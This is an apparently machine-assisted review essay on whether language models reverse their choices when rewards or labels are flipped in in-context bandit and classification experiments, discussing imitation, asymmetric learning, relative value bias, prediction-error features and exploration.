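In *Semantic Anchors*, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a film-review task fell to 47.4% when it was given eight examples with flipped labels, compared with 92.5% with correct examples and 90.4% with none. The flipped labels had a strong effect on the model but did not fully reverse its answers. The paper concludes that models with up to 12 billion parameters can't override what labels mean, because its "override rate" was zero. But the rate would be zero for any model, because an answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

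Models can need many examples to learn reversed labels when the labels have familiar meanings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed far more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a new persona. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with the most examples tested.

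Current models follow flipped labels closely when they have weaker expectations. Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, asked five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, to classify short protein-like molecules. They scored the models with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. Removing the examples lowered the score by 0.223 on average, and giving them wrong labels lowered it by 0.432. Applied to these labels, the reversal ratio is

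$$\frac{0.432 - 0.223}{0.223} \approx 0.94.$$

The ratio is only a rough guide because its baseline is a prompt with no examples rather than one with unlabelled examples. Two of the five tasks also had three classes, so a wrong label in those tasks didn't determine a single opposite answer. Still, wrong labels hurt performance more than having no examples did in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task, including all 15 that involved general-purpose language models.

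### Imitation or weak reinforcement?

Imitation can explain why flipping labels has a large effect and flipping rewards has a small one. A label is the output the model has to produce, so flipping it changes what the model can copy. Flipping a reward leaves the past action in the prompt unchanged, so a model that copies actions will keep copying it. The closest counterpart to a label is therefore the action, which makes Kwon and colleagues' comparison of rewards with labels misleading.

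Eight flipped labels cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on film reviews almost in half, but the model still improved at sorting bank messages when Monea and colleagues gave it hundreds of past answers with "correct" and "wrong" swapped. Although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, the difference is in the direction we would expect from imitation.

Alternatively, the models may be reinforcement learners that respond weakly to reward. Such a learner might repeat its choices too often because it learns much more from good results than from bad ones. Psychologists have considered the same explanation for people, who repeat their choices more than standard learning models predict. Hoxha and colleagues distinguish this explanation from "gradual perseveration", or repeating choices out of habit.

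Kwon and colleagues' results without scores favour perseveration. Seeing the worst program without a score raised the model's chance of writing it again from 0.7% to 3.1%, which should not happen if the model repeats actions only because it learns too much from good rewards. When the model also saw the program's true low score, the chance was still 2.5%. Learning too little from bad scores could explain a small fall from 0.7%, but not a rise to more than three times that rate.

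Pure imitation doesn't fit the results either, because the scores consistently moved the leave-one-out differences in the right direction. It also doesn't explain why extra copies of the best program had a large effect while extra copies of the worst had little. The results best fit a model that mainly imitates past attempts, prefers those it would judge to be good anyway, and gives some extra weight to their scores. This evidence comes mostly from one model with 9 billion parameters, and larger models may weigh scores more heavily, as they do labels.

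If imitation and reward add up in this way, a model's response to reward could be visible in a bandit but not in coding tasks. If the prompt shows five visits each to Planet X and Planet Y, copying makes both equally likely, so even a weak response to reward could decide the next choice, and reversing the rewards could reverse that choice. If the prompt shows nine visits to X and one to Y, copying makes X more likely under both true and reversed rewards, and the same model might appear not to respond to the sign of the reward.

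## Do language models treat losses as the mirror image of gains?

A model's choices under true and reversed rewards can mirror each other only if it learns as much from a bad outcome as from an equally good one. Researchers who fit learning rules to language models' choices in bandits have found that the models learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. This imbalance would make the effect of a reversal too strong in some tasks and too weak in others, but the model would still come to prefer what it used to avoid. Some of the imbalance may come from how researchers measure it.

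### Learning more from wins than from losses

In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude v1.3 play slot machines. There were four casinos with two machines each, and Claude visited each casino 24 times. A machine paid either 50 cents or nothing. In two casinos, one machine paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the other two, both machines had the same odds. The prompt listed every past visit and its payout.

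They then fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The average rate was 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. At these rates, a learner that expects 25 cents from a machine raises its estimate to about 47 cents after one win, then needs six losses in a row to return to 25. People show a similar but weaker imbalance in the same task.

*CogBench* (2024) uses this experiment to measure "optimism bias" in a set of psychological tests for language models. Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate to outcomes that were better than expected and outcomes that were worse, so their estimates can't show whether the models in their planet task had the same bias.

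Schubert and colleagues ran two more experiments in which each choice of machine won or lost a point. In one, the prompt also reported the result the other machine would have given. Claude again learned more from results that were better than expected when they came from the machine it had chosen, but for the other machine it learned more from results that were worse than expected. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias, because in both cases the learner gives more weight to evidence that it chose well.

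In the other experiment, another player made half of the visits in some blocks, which the prompt described with wording such as "someone else played Machine H". For its own visits, Claude's learning rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's visits, a single rate for good and bad surprises fitted best. If a reversal experiment gives the model a fixed record of past choices, attributing those choices to someone else may make the model respond more evenly to true and reversed rewards.

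### How unequal learning rates distort a reversal

Suppose a machine wins a point with probability $p$ and otherwise loses one. A learner that keeps playing it will end up with an estimate that fluctuates around the value where the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$Q = \frac{p\,\alpha_+ - (1-p)\,\alpha_-}{p\,\alpha_+ + (1-p)\,\alpha_-}.$$

If the two learning rates are equal, this equals the machine's true average. The table shows the result for Claude's rates of 0.35 and 0.08.

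| Chance of winning | True average (points) | Learner's estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.49 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.35 |

The learner overrates every machine, especially the middling ones, so it can barely tell the 90% machine from the 60% one (its estimates differ by 0.21 points) but easily tells the 40% machine from the 10% one (0.84 points). The true gap is 0.6 points in both pairs.

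Negating the rewards turns a 90% machine into a 10% machine and a 60% machine into a 40% machine. With the softmax slope of 3 used earlier, the learner chooses the 90% machine 65.6% of the time under true rewards and 7.5% of the time under negated ones. If it has no preference without rewards, the reversal ratio is

$$\frac{50 - 7.5}{65.6 - 50} \approx 2.7.$$

This learner learns more than four times as fast from wins as from losses, yet an experimenter might conclude that it is especially sensitive to losses. Starting with the 40% and 10% machines instead would give a ratio of about 0.37 for the same learner, and machines that win 75% and 25% of the time would give exactly 1. This is another reason to use odds that are symmetric around 50%, or to test both a rich pair and the corresponding poor one.

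These figures assume long records that cover both machines. In short records the effect can reverse, as in the earlier example where a learner had made only one choice.

Schubert and colleagues' last two experiments already contain this comparison. Half of the blocks were rich, with machines that won 90% and 60% of the time, and half were poor, with machines that won 40% and 10% of the time. Since the machines were named with arbitrary letters, the poor blocks were sign-reversed versions of the rich ones. They report regret averaged over both kinds of block. Reporting it separately for each kind would show whether Claude found the better machine more easily in the poor blocks, as its fitted learning rates predict.

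### Is the imbalance real?

Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on thousands of similar bandit tasks. Networks trained this way come close to ideal Bayesian learning, yet their fitted learning rates showed the same three patterns as Claude's. Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric learning may be rational in these tasks.

The fitting procedure may also find an imbalance where there is none, as happened with the unbiased Bayesian learner in *Bias or Optimality?*. Such a learner's estimates mirror each other. If it starts with all win rates equally likely and sees three wins in four tries, it estimates a win rate of 4/6. With rewards reversed, it sees one win in four and estimates 2/6, which is as far below one half as 4/6 is above it. So unequal fitted rates don't prove that a model would treat losses and gains asymmetrically.

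Habit could produce the same results. A model that tends to repeat its choices will seem to ignore its losses and to discount good news about the machine it didn't choose. A habit based on the model's own past choices need not extend to another player's choices, and it would persist if rewards were reversed. Schubert and colleagues did not fit a rule with a habit term, and they acknowledge that some other process could explain the pattern. Habit seems a plausible explanation for at least part of the pattern, given how strongly past attempts affected repetition in Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

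#### When confirmation bias leaves the mirror intact

A model with confirmation bias can still treat losses as the mirror image of gains. Suppose a model chooses between two machines and is shown the payouts of both, once with true rewards and once with negated ones. Its preferences start neutral in both runs and then become opposite. When machine A pays well in the true run, the model has typically chosen A, so the payout is good news about its choice. In the negated run, it has typically chosen B, so the same payout, now negated, is bad news about the machine it rejected. Both outcomes confirm the model's choice, so it applies the same high learning rate to both, and its estimates remain mirror images.

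If a fixed record says in both versions of the prompt that the model chose A, the payout confirms that choice in one version and contradicts it in the other. A model with confirmation bias therefore learns at different rates in the two versions, which can make the reversal look less complete than it would in live play with both payouts visible.

### Judging rewards by comparison

A model might also judge a reward by how it compares with nearby rewards rather than by its size. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, tested this with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs:

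| Pair | Worse machine's average | Better machine's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $18 |
| 2 | $21 | $24 |
| 3 | $27 | $30 |
| 4 | $33 | $36 |

The model chose between the machines in each pair five times, and after each choice the prompt recorded what both machines had paid. In a transfer test, the model then chose between every possible pair of machines without further feedback. The whole record stayed in the prompt, so the model had all the information it needed.

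By the fifth round, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine in each pair nearly 99% of the time. In 83% of transfer-test runs, though, it preferred an $18 machine that had been the better one in its pair to a $21 machine that had been the worse one in its pair. The preference disappeared when the difference was large, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in 90% of runs.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects:

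- Adding a comparison to each line of the record, such as "which is 4 dollars more than", made the bias stronger. GPT-4 Turbo then chose $21 over $18 in only 3% of runs.
- Listing each payout on its own line, so that the pairs were less obvious, raised this figure to 87%.
- Asking the model to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing raised it to 97%.

The model could compare the dollar amounts but often didn't unless the prompt encouraged it. Llama 2 70B showed no clear bias with the basic prompt but a strong one when the record included comparisons.

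In a larger follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) ran four models on five bandit tasks. Adding comparisons to the record raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%. With comparisons, the models were biased in four of the five tasks towards machines that had been better within their pair, up from two tasks with the plain record.

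The bias doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Gemma 7B, tested without it, chose machines with higher relative value 91% of the time when the record included comparisons. A perfect player would have done so 62.5% of the time.

### Adding a constant is different from negating

Hayes and colleagues fitted a learning rule in which the value of a reward $x$ is a mixture of two scores:

$$v(x) = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}.$$

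Each score rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 using $(x - \min)/(\max - \min)$. The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest rewards so far in the whole task for $x_{\text{abs}}$, and in the current round for $x_{\text{rel}}$. The weight $\omega$ averaged 0.13 with the plain record and 0.26 with comparisons, so absolute values still mattered more.

Adding $100 to every reward doesn't change $v$, because the minimum and maximum also rise by $100. Replacing every reward $x$ with $c - x$ turns $v$ into $1 - v$ for any $c$. The fitted estimates start at 0.5, which is neutral on this scale, so a learner of this kind with a single learning rate mirrors its responses exactly under both negation and reflection, unlike the simple learner described earlier.

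The mistakes reverse as well. Under true rewards, a model with a strong relative bias wrongly prefers the $18 machine to the $21 one. After negation, these machines pay −$18 and −$21, so the first is now better. But the model now prefers the −$21 machine, because −$21 is the better payoff in its own pair (the other machine pays −$24), while −$18 is the worse payoff in its pair. Since the model is wrong both times, an experimenter who looked only at accuracy on this comparison would see the same low score before and after negation and could miss the reversal.

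Nobody in these studies added a constant to all the rewards, and the rule's good fit is not evidence that a model would ignore one. Both the absolute and relative scores adjust to the range of rewards, so every version of the rule that Hayes and colleagues compared predicts that a constant would make no difference. The first study gives some indirect support for this prediction, because each machine pays $6 more than its counterpart in the previous pair. GPT-4 Turbo learned to choose the better machine whether the payoffs were about $15 and $18 or about $33 and $36.

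A constant that pushes rewards below zero could have a different effect, because it would turn wins into losses. Subtracting $40 from every machine's payout would leave the differences between machines unchanged, but the prompt would describe a series of losses. A reversal experiment that negates positive rewards both turns wins into losses and reverses the order of the rewards. To separate the two effects, the experimenter could add a condition in which all rewards are negative but their order is unchanged.

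### Payoffs worded as losses and penalties

One of the five tasks in Hayes and colleagues' follow-up includes losses. In one pair of machines, one pays 1 euro 75% of the time and the other pays 1 euro 25% of the time. A second pair negates these rewards, so one machine costs 1 euro 75% of the time and the other costs 1 euro 25% of the time. The outcome is otherwise zero. Two more pairs have stakes of 0.10 euros. A model that treats losses as the mirror image of gains should learn to avoid the machine that costs money more often as quickly as it learns to choose the one that pays more often.

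Hayes and colleagues plotted the learning curve for each pair but did not test whether gains and losses differ, because they were studying relative value. They also told the models in the prompt that winning money and avoiding losses were equally important. Equal results for gains and losses would therefore show that a model can treat the two alike when told to, but it might not do so by default.

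Other studies express the sign in words. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave models a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychology experiment with four sources of winnings that may also take points away. Each treasure chest in the prompt gives a reward and sometimes a penalty, and the record lists the two amounts separately. An experimenter could reverse the payoffs by swapping the two amounts. The model would then have to weigh them against each other, which would make this a harder test than changing a single number.

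In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average. As its record of successes and failures grew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts, although its stated chance of success fell only slightly. This suggests the model gave losses more weight than gains, which is the opposite of optimism bias. But its stated chances may not have been the estimates behind its decisions, and declining a contract also let it avoid the work.

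#### How good is a gain, and how bad is a loss?

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each amount had its own prompt, eight of the nine instruction-tuned models gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −26. For small amounts, its ratings were four times as far from zero for gains as for losses.

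The imbalance mostly went away when the models could compare amounts. Marks and Vollberg tested this with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. When the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, GPT-5 nano treated gains and losses alike, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. When the prompt instead contained the model's earlier ratings, the results were mixed. A bandit record also shows many outcomes together, so ratings of isolated amounts are probably a poor guide to how a model will treat losses in a bandit.

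The models' choices gave a similar result. Marks and Vollberg offered the nine models gambles and estimated their loss aversion, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A loss aversion of 2 means that losing £10 matters as much as winning £20. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. One model's choices fitted the rule used to estimate loss aversion too poorly for its estimate to mean much.

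These results are encouraging for reversal experiments because they suggest that most models can weigh a loss about as heavily as a gain. But the prompts stated the odds and amounts, so the models didn't have to learn them. A model that weighs stated losses correctly could still underweight losses when it has to learn from a long record of them.

The ratings also suggest that negation and reflection may not be interchangeable. When amounts were rated separately, even small ones often received near-maximum ratings, so whether an amount was a gain or a loss mattered much more than its size. A model that reacts strongly to the idea of losing might respond more to the minus signs in negated rewards than to the zeros in reflected ones.

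### Does Llama compute a signed error?

Slow learning is hard to distinguish from habit or relative judgement by behaviour alone, so researchers have looked for a prediction error inside the networks. If a model computes a prediction error, negating the rewards should reverse the error's sign.

In tasks with several steps, an action that pays nothing may still lead somewhere valuable. The temporal-difference (TD) error takes this into account:

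$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a) - Q(s, a_{\text{taken}}).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that slightly discounts future rewards. Suppose a learner expects 6 points from going left. Going left earns no immediate points but leads to a state where the best action is worth 9 points. The TD error is then about +3, and the learner should raise its estimate for going left.

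Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this quantity in Llama 3 70B. The model played a game in which it went left or right to find an apple or an orange, then left or right again to earn points. Each run had 30 rounds, and the moves in the first seven were random. The 70B model often found the best route, but the 8B version did no better than chance.

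Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from TD errors, predicted the larger model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards. A rule that repeated common actions predicted them worse than chance, which is evidence against pure copying in this task. Demircan and colleagues did not test a combination of Q-learning and habit, but suggest it as a next step.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break down a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that best matched the TD error had a correlation of 0.58 with it. When they switched this feature off, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least related to the TD error did not make the choices less like Q-learning. So the model seems to use the best-matching feature when choosing.

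#### The feature may not have a sign

A feature can correlate with the TD error even if it represents only good surprises. Features in this kind of autoencoder can't take negative values, though a single feature could still represent a signed error by normally staying above zero and falling when something disappointing happens. If TD errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a feature that tracked positive errors and stayed at zero for negative ones would have a correlation of about 0.86 with the TD error, well above the 0.58 that Demircan and colleagues found.

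In the examples shown, the feature changes along with the TD error after an unexpected reward or outcome. To settle the question, one could calculate separate correlations for positive and negative errors, or check whether the feature's response reverses when the reward signs are reversed.

TD errors don't have to involve reward. In another experiment, Llama read sequences of words generated by a random walk through a hidden network, with no rewards. Some features again matched TD errors, but for predictions about which words would come up later. Switching off one of these features reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9% (the best possible was 25%). The model may therefore have a general way of tracking how events differ from predictions, which would help it learn what follows an action without making it prefer actions that lead to reward.

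#### What happened when the signs were swapped

Demircan and colleagues tested reversed rewards in an additional analysis of a third task. Llama read the moves of a Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid and predicted each next move. The agent lost a point for every ordinary move and gained one for reaching the goal. Removing the rewards from the prompt made Llama's later predictions less accurate. Swapping the plus and minus signs also reduced their accuracy, but by less.

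With swapped signs, every ordinary move earns a point and reaching the goal loses one, so an agent seeking points would avoid the goal. In the recorded moves, the agent still headed straight for it. If Llama had predicted that the agent would pursue the points shown, its predictions should have been worse with swapped rewards than with no rewards, but they were not.

This is weak evidence that Llama would ignore reversed rewards in its own choices. The prompt gave the aim as reaching the goal in as few steps as possible, so Llama didn't need the rewards to know what the agent was trying to do. Even with the rewards swapped, the goal was the only place with a different number, so the rewards still showed where it was. Llama could therefore use them to predict the agent's moves without knowing which rewards were good, which it would need to know to choose its own moves.

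Demircan and colleagues report only prediction accuracy for the swapped rewards, not what happened to the TD features, so it is unknown whether the internal signal changed sign.

### What "dopamine neurons" track

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals while models solved mathematics problems. They define the value of a partly written solution as the chance that the model will reach the right answer, and estimate it by having the model finish the solution several times. The TD error is about +0.5 if a new paragraph raises this chance from 30% to 80%, and about −0.5 if a mistake in the paragraph lowers it from 80% to 30%.

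Xu and colleagues trained small networks, known as probes, to predict the value and the TD error from the model's internal activity. Fewer than 1% of the model's neurons were enough to predict the value about as well as all of them, and the researchers call these value neurons. A similarly small group predicts the TD error. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. In the examples they show, one dopamine neuron's activity rises when the model finds a key step and drops when the model makes a mistake.

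This is better evidence of a signed signal than a single correlation would be, because the examples include both directions. But the signal is fairly weak. In one model, the correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though Xu and colleagues had left out paragraphs with small errors.

The causal tests mainly concern the value neurons. Switching off 1% of the neurons in one layer, chosen for their importance to the value probe, cut a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 1.2%. Switching off the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. In another layer, switching off the value neurons lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 points but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4. Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because they can't rule out that the chosen neurons matter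 for other reasons, such as unusually large activity.

Xu and colleagues did not test negated rewards, and their experiment has no obvious place for them. The model never sees a reward in its prompt, and "reward" is the researchers' name for whether the final answer is right. Negating that label when training the probe would not reveal anything, because the probe could use the same neurons and reverse its output. The neurons carry information about whether the model is on track to answer correctly. A model could use such information to solve problems without responding to the numbers an experimenter writes beside its past attempts.

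Demircan and colleagues' fruit game would be a better place to look for a reversed error. An experimenter could give Llama the same record of moves twice, once with the true points and once with negated ones, and measure both the TD feature and the next choice. If the feature reversed but the choice didn't, the model would represent the sign, but a later process, such as habit, would override it. If neither reversed, the problem would be in how the model reads or evaluates the rewards. The experimenter could then change the feature's activity directly to test whether this alone reverses the choice.

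## Can a model that rarely explores show a reversal?

In a live bandit, a model's own choices determine which rewards it sees. A model that starts on Planet X and never leaves will visit X just as often when the experimenter reverses the rewards. It may be ignoring the sign, or it may be staying because it has never seen a reward from Planet Y. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the lack of a reversal is weak evidence that the model ignores the sign unless the experimenter knows how much it explores.

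### How often GPT-4 dropped the best button

Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. They called it a suffix failure when a model never pressed the best button again after some point. The table shows how often GPT-4 went the whole second half of a run without pressing that button, with ten runs per prompt.

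| Prompt or algorithm | Runs without the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, full list of past rounds, answer only | 50% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 50% |
| The same, with averages instead of the list | 60% |
| The same, with a hint to explore | 70% |
| Hint, averages and reasoning | 30% |
| Hint, averages and a second reminder to reason | 0% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% |
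| Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm | 2% |

The greedy algorithm tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far. UCB adds a bonus for buttons it has tried less often. The greedy algorithm's choices after the first round depend entirely on reward, but it abandons the best button in about half of its runs because it happens to get low early rewards from it.

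Only the prompt with the hint, the averages and the second reminder led GPT-4 to explore well. In a longer test of this prompt, with 40 runs of 200 rounds each, GPT-4 dropped the best button in 3% of runs. Replacing the averages with the full list raised this to 12%. Two prompts that asked for a probability for each button also avoided suffix failures, but with them GPT-4 pressed all five buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had seen.

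Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not reverse the rewards. Reflection would make the best button give a reward 40% of the time and the others 60%, so a reward-following model should drop that button. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 already dropped it in half of its runs under true rewards. An experimenter who looked only at reversed runs could mistake the same behavior for a reversal. Comparing the two conditions would still give only weak evidence with ten runs each, because the standard error of the difference would be about 22 percentage points.

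### Commitment when neither arm is better

In the planet game, Wang and colleagues found that models also commit to one planet when neither is better. With both planets giving a reward 25% of the time and the models at their least random setting, at least 80% of visits went to a single planet in 97% of runs for DeepSeek, 95% for Gemini 2.5 and 90% for GPT-4.1. Averaging over all runs hid this commitment for DeepSeek, whose visits were split almost evenly overall.

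DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of empty visits, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. When X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%, the three models went to X on 95% to 98% of visits. They also almost always tried X first, so the high rates may reflect that first choice rather than learning.

Wang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to slow learning combined with near-deterministic choice. The fitted learning rates were low, and the softmax slope was almost always close to 5, the highest value the fit allowed.

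A slope of 5 is too low to explain such persistence. A planet that pays 25% of the time has an estimated value of about 0.25, and an untried planet keeps its starting value of 0. The fitted rule would then return to the familiar planet with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-5 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.78$$

and leave it on about 22% of visits, far more often than the models did. Either the true slope is above 5 or something else, such as habit, keeps the models where they are. The difference matters because only a habit would survive a reversal of the rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a habit term in future work.

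### How the order of the arms can imitate a reversal

Suppose a model ignores rewards and always visits whichever planet the prompt lists first. The experimenter reverses the rewards, so that X, the richer planet, now looks poorer than Y. The model appears indifferent to the sign if the prompt lists X first, but appears to have reversed its choices completely if the prompt lists Y first.

Suppose a model sticks with the first planet listed, and the experimenter's program lists the better-looking planet first in each condition. The model will go from always choosing X to never choosing it, and with a baseline of 50%, the reversal ratio will be a perfect 1. A run with true rewards and the listing order from the reversed condition would show that the order caused the change.

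The order of the planets can also hide a real response to reward. For example, a model might try the first planet three times, stay there for good if any try is rewarded, and otherwise switch permanently to the other planet. Suppose X gives a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, and reflection swaps these probabilities. When X comes first, the model leaves it in $0.25^3 \approx 2\%$ of runs with true rewards and $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ with reversed ones.

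| Planet listed first | Runs that settle on X, true rewards | Runs that settle on X, reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 58% |
| Y | 42% | 2% |
| Average of both orders | 70% | 30% |

When X comes first, the model still prefers X after the reversal. When Y comes first, it prefers Y even before the reversal, as though it had failed to learn. Averaged over the two orders, the choice rates before and after the reversal mirror each other exactly around 50%.

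This rule is only an illustration, but its predictions are fairly close to the results of Wang and colleagues. Under the rule, a model settles on X in 98% of runs when X gives a reward 75% of the time, and in 58% of runs when both planets give one 25% of the time. Gemini went to X on 98% and 61% of visits in those conditions. If Gemini does follow something like this rule, it would still visit X more than half the time if the rewards were reflected without changing the order, and an experimenter might conclude that it couldn't reverse.

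#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to list each arm first in half of the runs. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) did not do this in its two-machine game, where machine 2 was always better. Qwen3-4B chose the better machine 89% of the time, compared with 25% to 38% for three other models. A model could score high without any learning if it preferred to answer "2", or low if it preferred "1". The scores are also hard to interpret because random choice scored 32%, well below the 50% expected with two machines.

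The experimenter should also vary the names independently of the order. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picking from long lists preferred early options even when the experimenters reversed the index numbers, so they mainly preferred a position. Another model might prefer a particular name. With more than two arms, the experimenter can rotate the payoffs among them. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), Ho, Zhu and colleagues used four card decks, two of them good, and moved the good payoffs through all six possible pairs of decks.

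Counterbalancing removes the bias from the average but not from any single run. A model that commits early provides little more than one independent observation per run, so 200 runs of 100 visits each are closer to 200 observations than to 20,000. Reporting how many runs settled on each arm is therefore better than pooling all the visits.

If a model rarely explores, the program can force it to sample both arms by choosing the first few visits, then let the model take over once it has seen rewards from each. After five forced visits to each planet, X has the better record in about 92% of runs and Y in about 2%, with ties in the rest. Because both planets have been visited equally often, a bias towards the most frequent action doesn't favour either one. The experimenter can also supply the whole history and ask for a single choice.

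### Choosing from a complete record

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploitation separately from exploration by giving the model a history of past rounds. They listed the reward of all five buttons in every round and asked which button had the highest average. They varied the number of rounds and how much better the best button was.

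GPT-5-mini answered all of these puzzles correctly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse, especially when the lists were long and the averages were close. Part of GPT-4's trouble in live bandits may therefore have come from misreading the list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found similar evidence in smaller tests with supplied histories. After 30 rounds of random presses, GPT-3.5 picked a button with the best average 34% of the time when given the full list and 82% of the time when given the averages.

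A sign test is cleaner in this setting than in live play. The record covers every arm equally, so the model cannot miss a reversal for lack of evidence. The model made none of the choices in the record, so its first choice cannot shape the later evidence, and it has no earlier choice of its own to repeat. Only the next choice matters, so the model has no reason to pick a poor-looking arm to learn more about it.

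Some of Harris and Slivkins's puzzles amount to a reversal test, although they did not reverse the rewards. In the hardest puzzles, every button had a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0 in each round. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a record of these rewards therefore produces another record that was equally likely to occur. If GPT-5-mini can reliably solve these puzzles, it should also solve the swapped versions, in which the right answer is the button that originally had the lowest average.

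That is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can use a reversed record, but weaker evidence that it would seek reward on its own, because the prompt specified exactly which calculation to make.

The contextual puzzles come closer to testing this. In these puzzles, each button's reward depended on numbers shown on a screen, and the prompt asked the model to maximize its reward in the next round. Harris and Slivkins drew the coefficients and the noise symmetrically around zero, so negating all the rewards produces an equally likely puzzle. In the two-button version, a model that picks the better button 80% of the time should, on average, pick that same button 20% of the time after negation. Any model that beats chance on these puzzles should therefore show a mirror response.

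GPT-5 models generally did better at this task than GPT-4 models of similar size. In a harder version with text descriptions and five actions, GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, which was correct about 70% of the time. A model might fail to reverse in such a puzzle only because the puzzle was too difficult for it.

### A live reversal with meaningful names

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) designed an experiment in *Semantic Bandits* to study the effect of names, but it is equivalent to reversing rewards in live play. Three arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one condition the names matched the rewards, so the arm called "Highest" gave 75 and the one called "Lowest" gave 25. In the other, they swapped these two names. The model would see the same thing if the names stayed in place and each reward $r$ became $100 - r$.

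The table shows regret in the bandit version of the task, measured against the rewards the model saw. A regret of 0 means the model always chose the best arm, and 1 means it always chose the worst. A model that responds only to reward has the same regret in both conditions, while one that responds only to names goes from 0 to 1.

| Model and type of name | Names fit the rewards | Names contradict the rewards |
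|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, words such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ranks | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B, words such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive" | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B, ranks | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, ranks | 0.04 | 0.79 |

Gemini reversed its choices fully in the first row and mostly in the second. With names such as "phenomenal", it explored about as well as UCB, and both had a regret of 0.15. Qwen's response depended heavily on the names. When the task was to recommend clothing, OLMo's regret went from 0.00 to 1.00 because it chose the worst arm in essentially every round. It hardly ever saw the other arms' rewards, so we can infer almost nothing from its apparent indifference to the reversal about how it would respond to a record that covered all three arms. With only ten runs per condition, small differences in the table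 are not reliable.

#### Negative rewards and exploration

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, giving −25, −50 and −75, which made all the rewards negative without changing which arm was best. The models explored considerably more, except where they had already been trying every arm. In a separate test, the program forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try another arm after a reward below zero, but Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing task with descriptive names.

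A model like OLMo might therefore look indifferent after reflection, because it never leaves its first arm. It might look fully reversed after negation, because the minus signs prompt it to try the other arms.

### Do newer models explore enough?

Newer models still often explore poorly, though not always because they commit too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to use one helper almost exclusively, often the worse one.

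GPT-5 could easily have chosen the worse helper by chance, because even after 25 questions to each, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be about 14 points, larger than the true difference of 10. It is more telling that GPT-5 settled on a helper within the first few rounds, when it had hardly any evidence.

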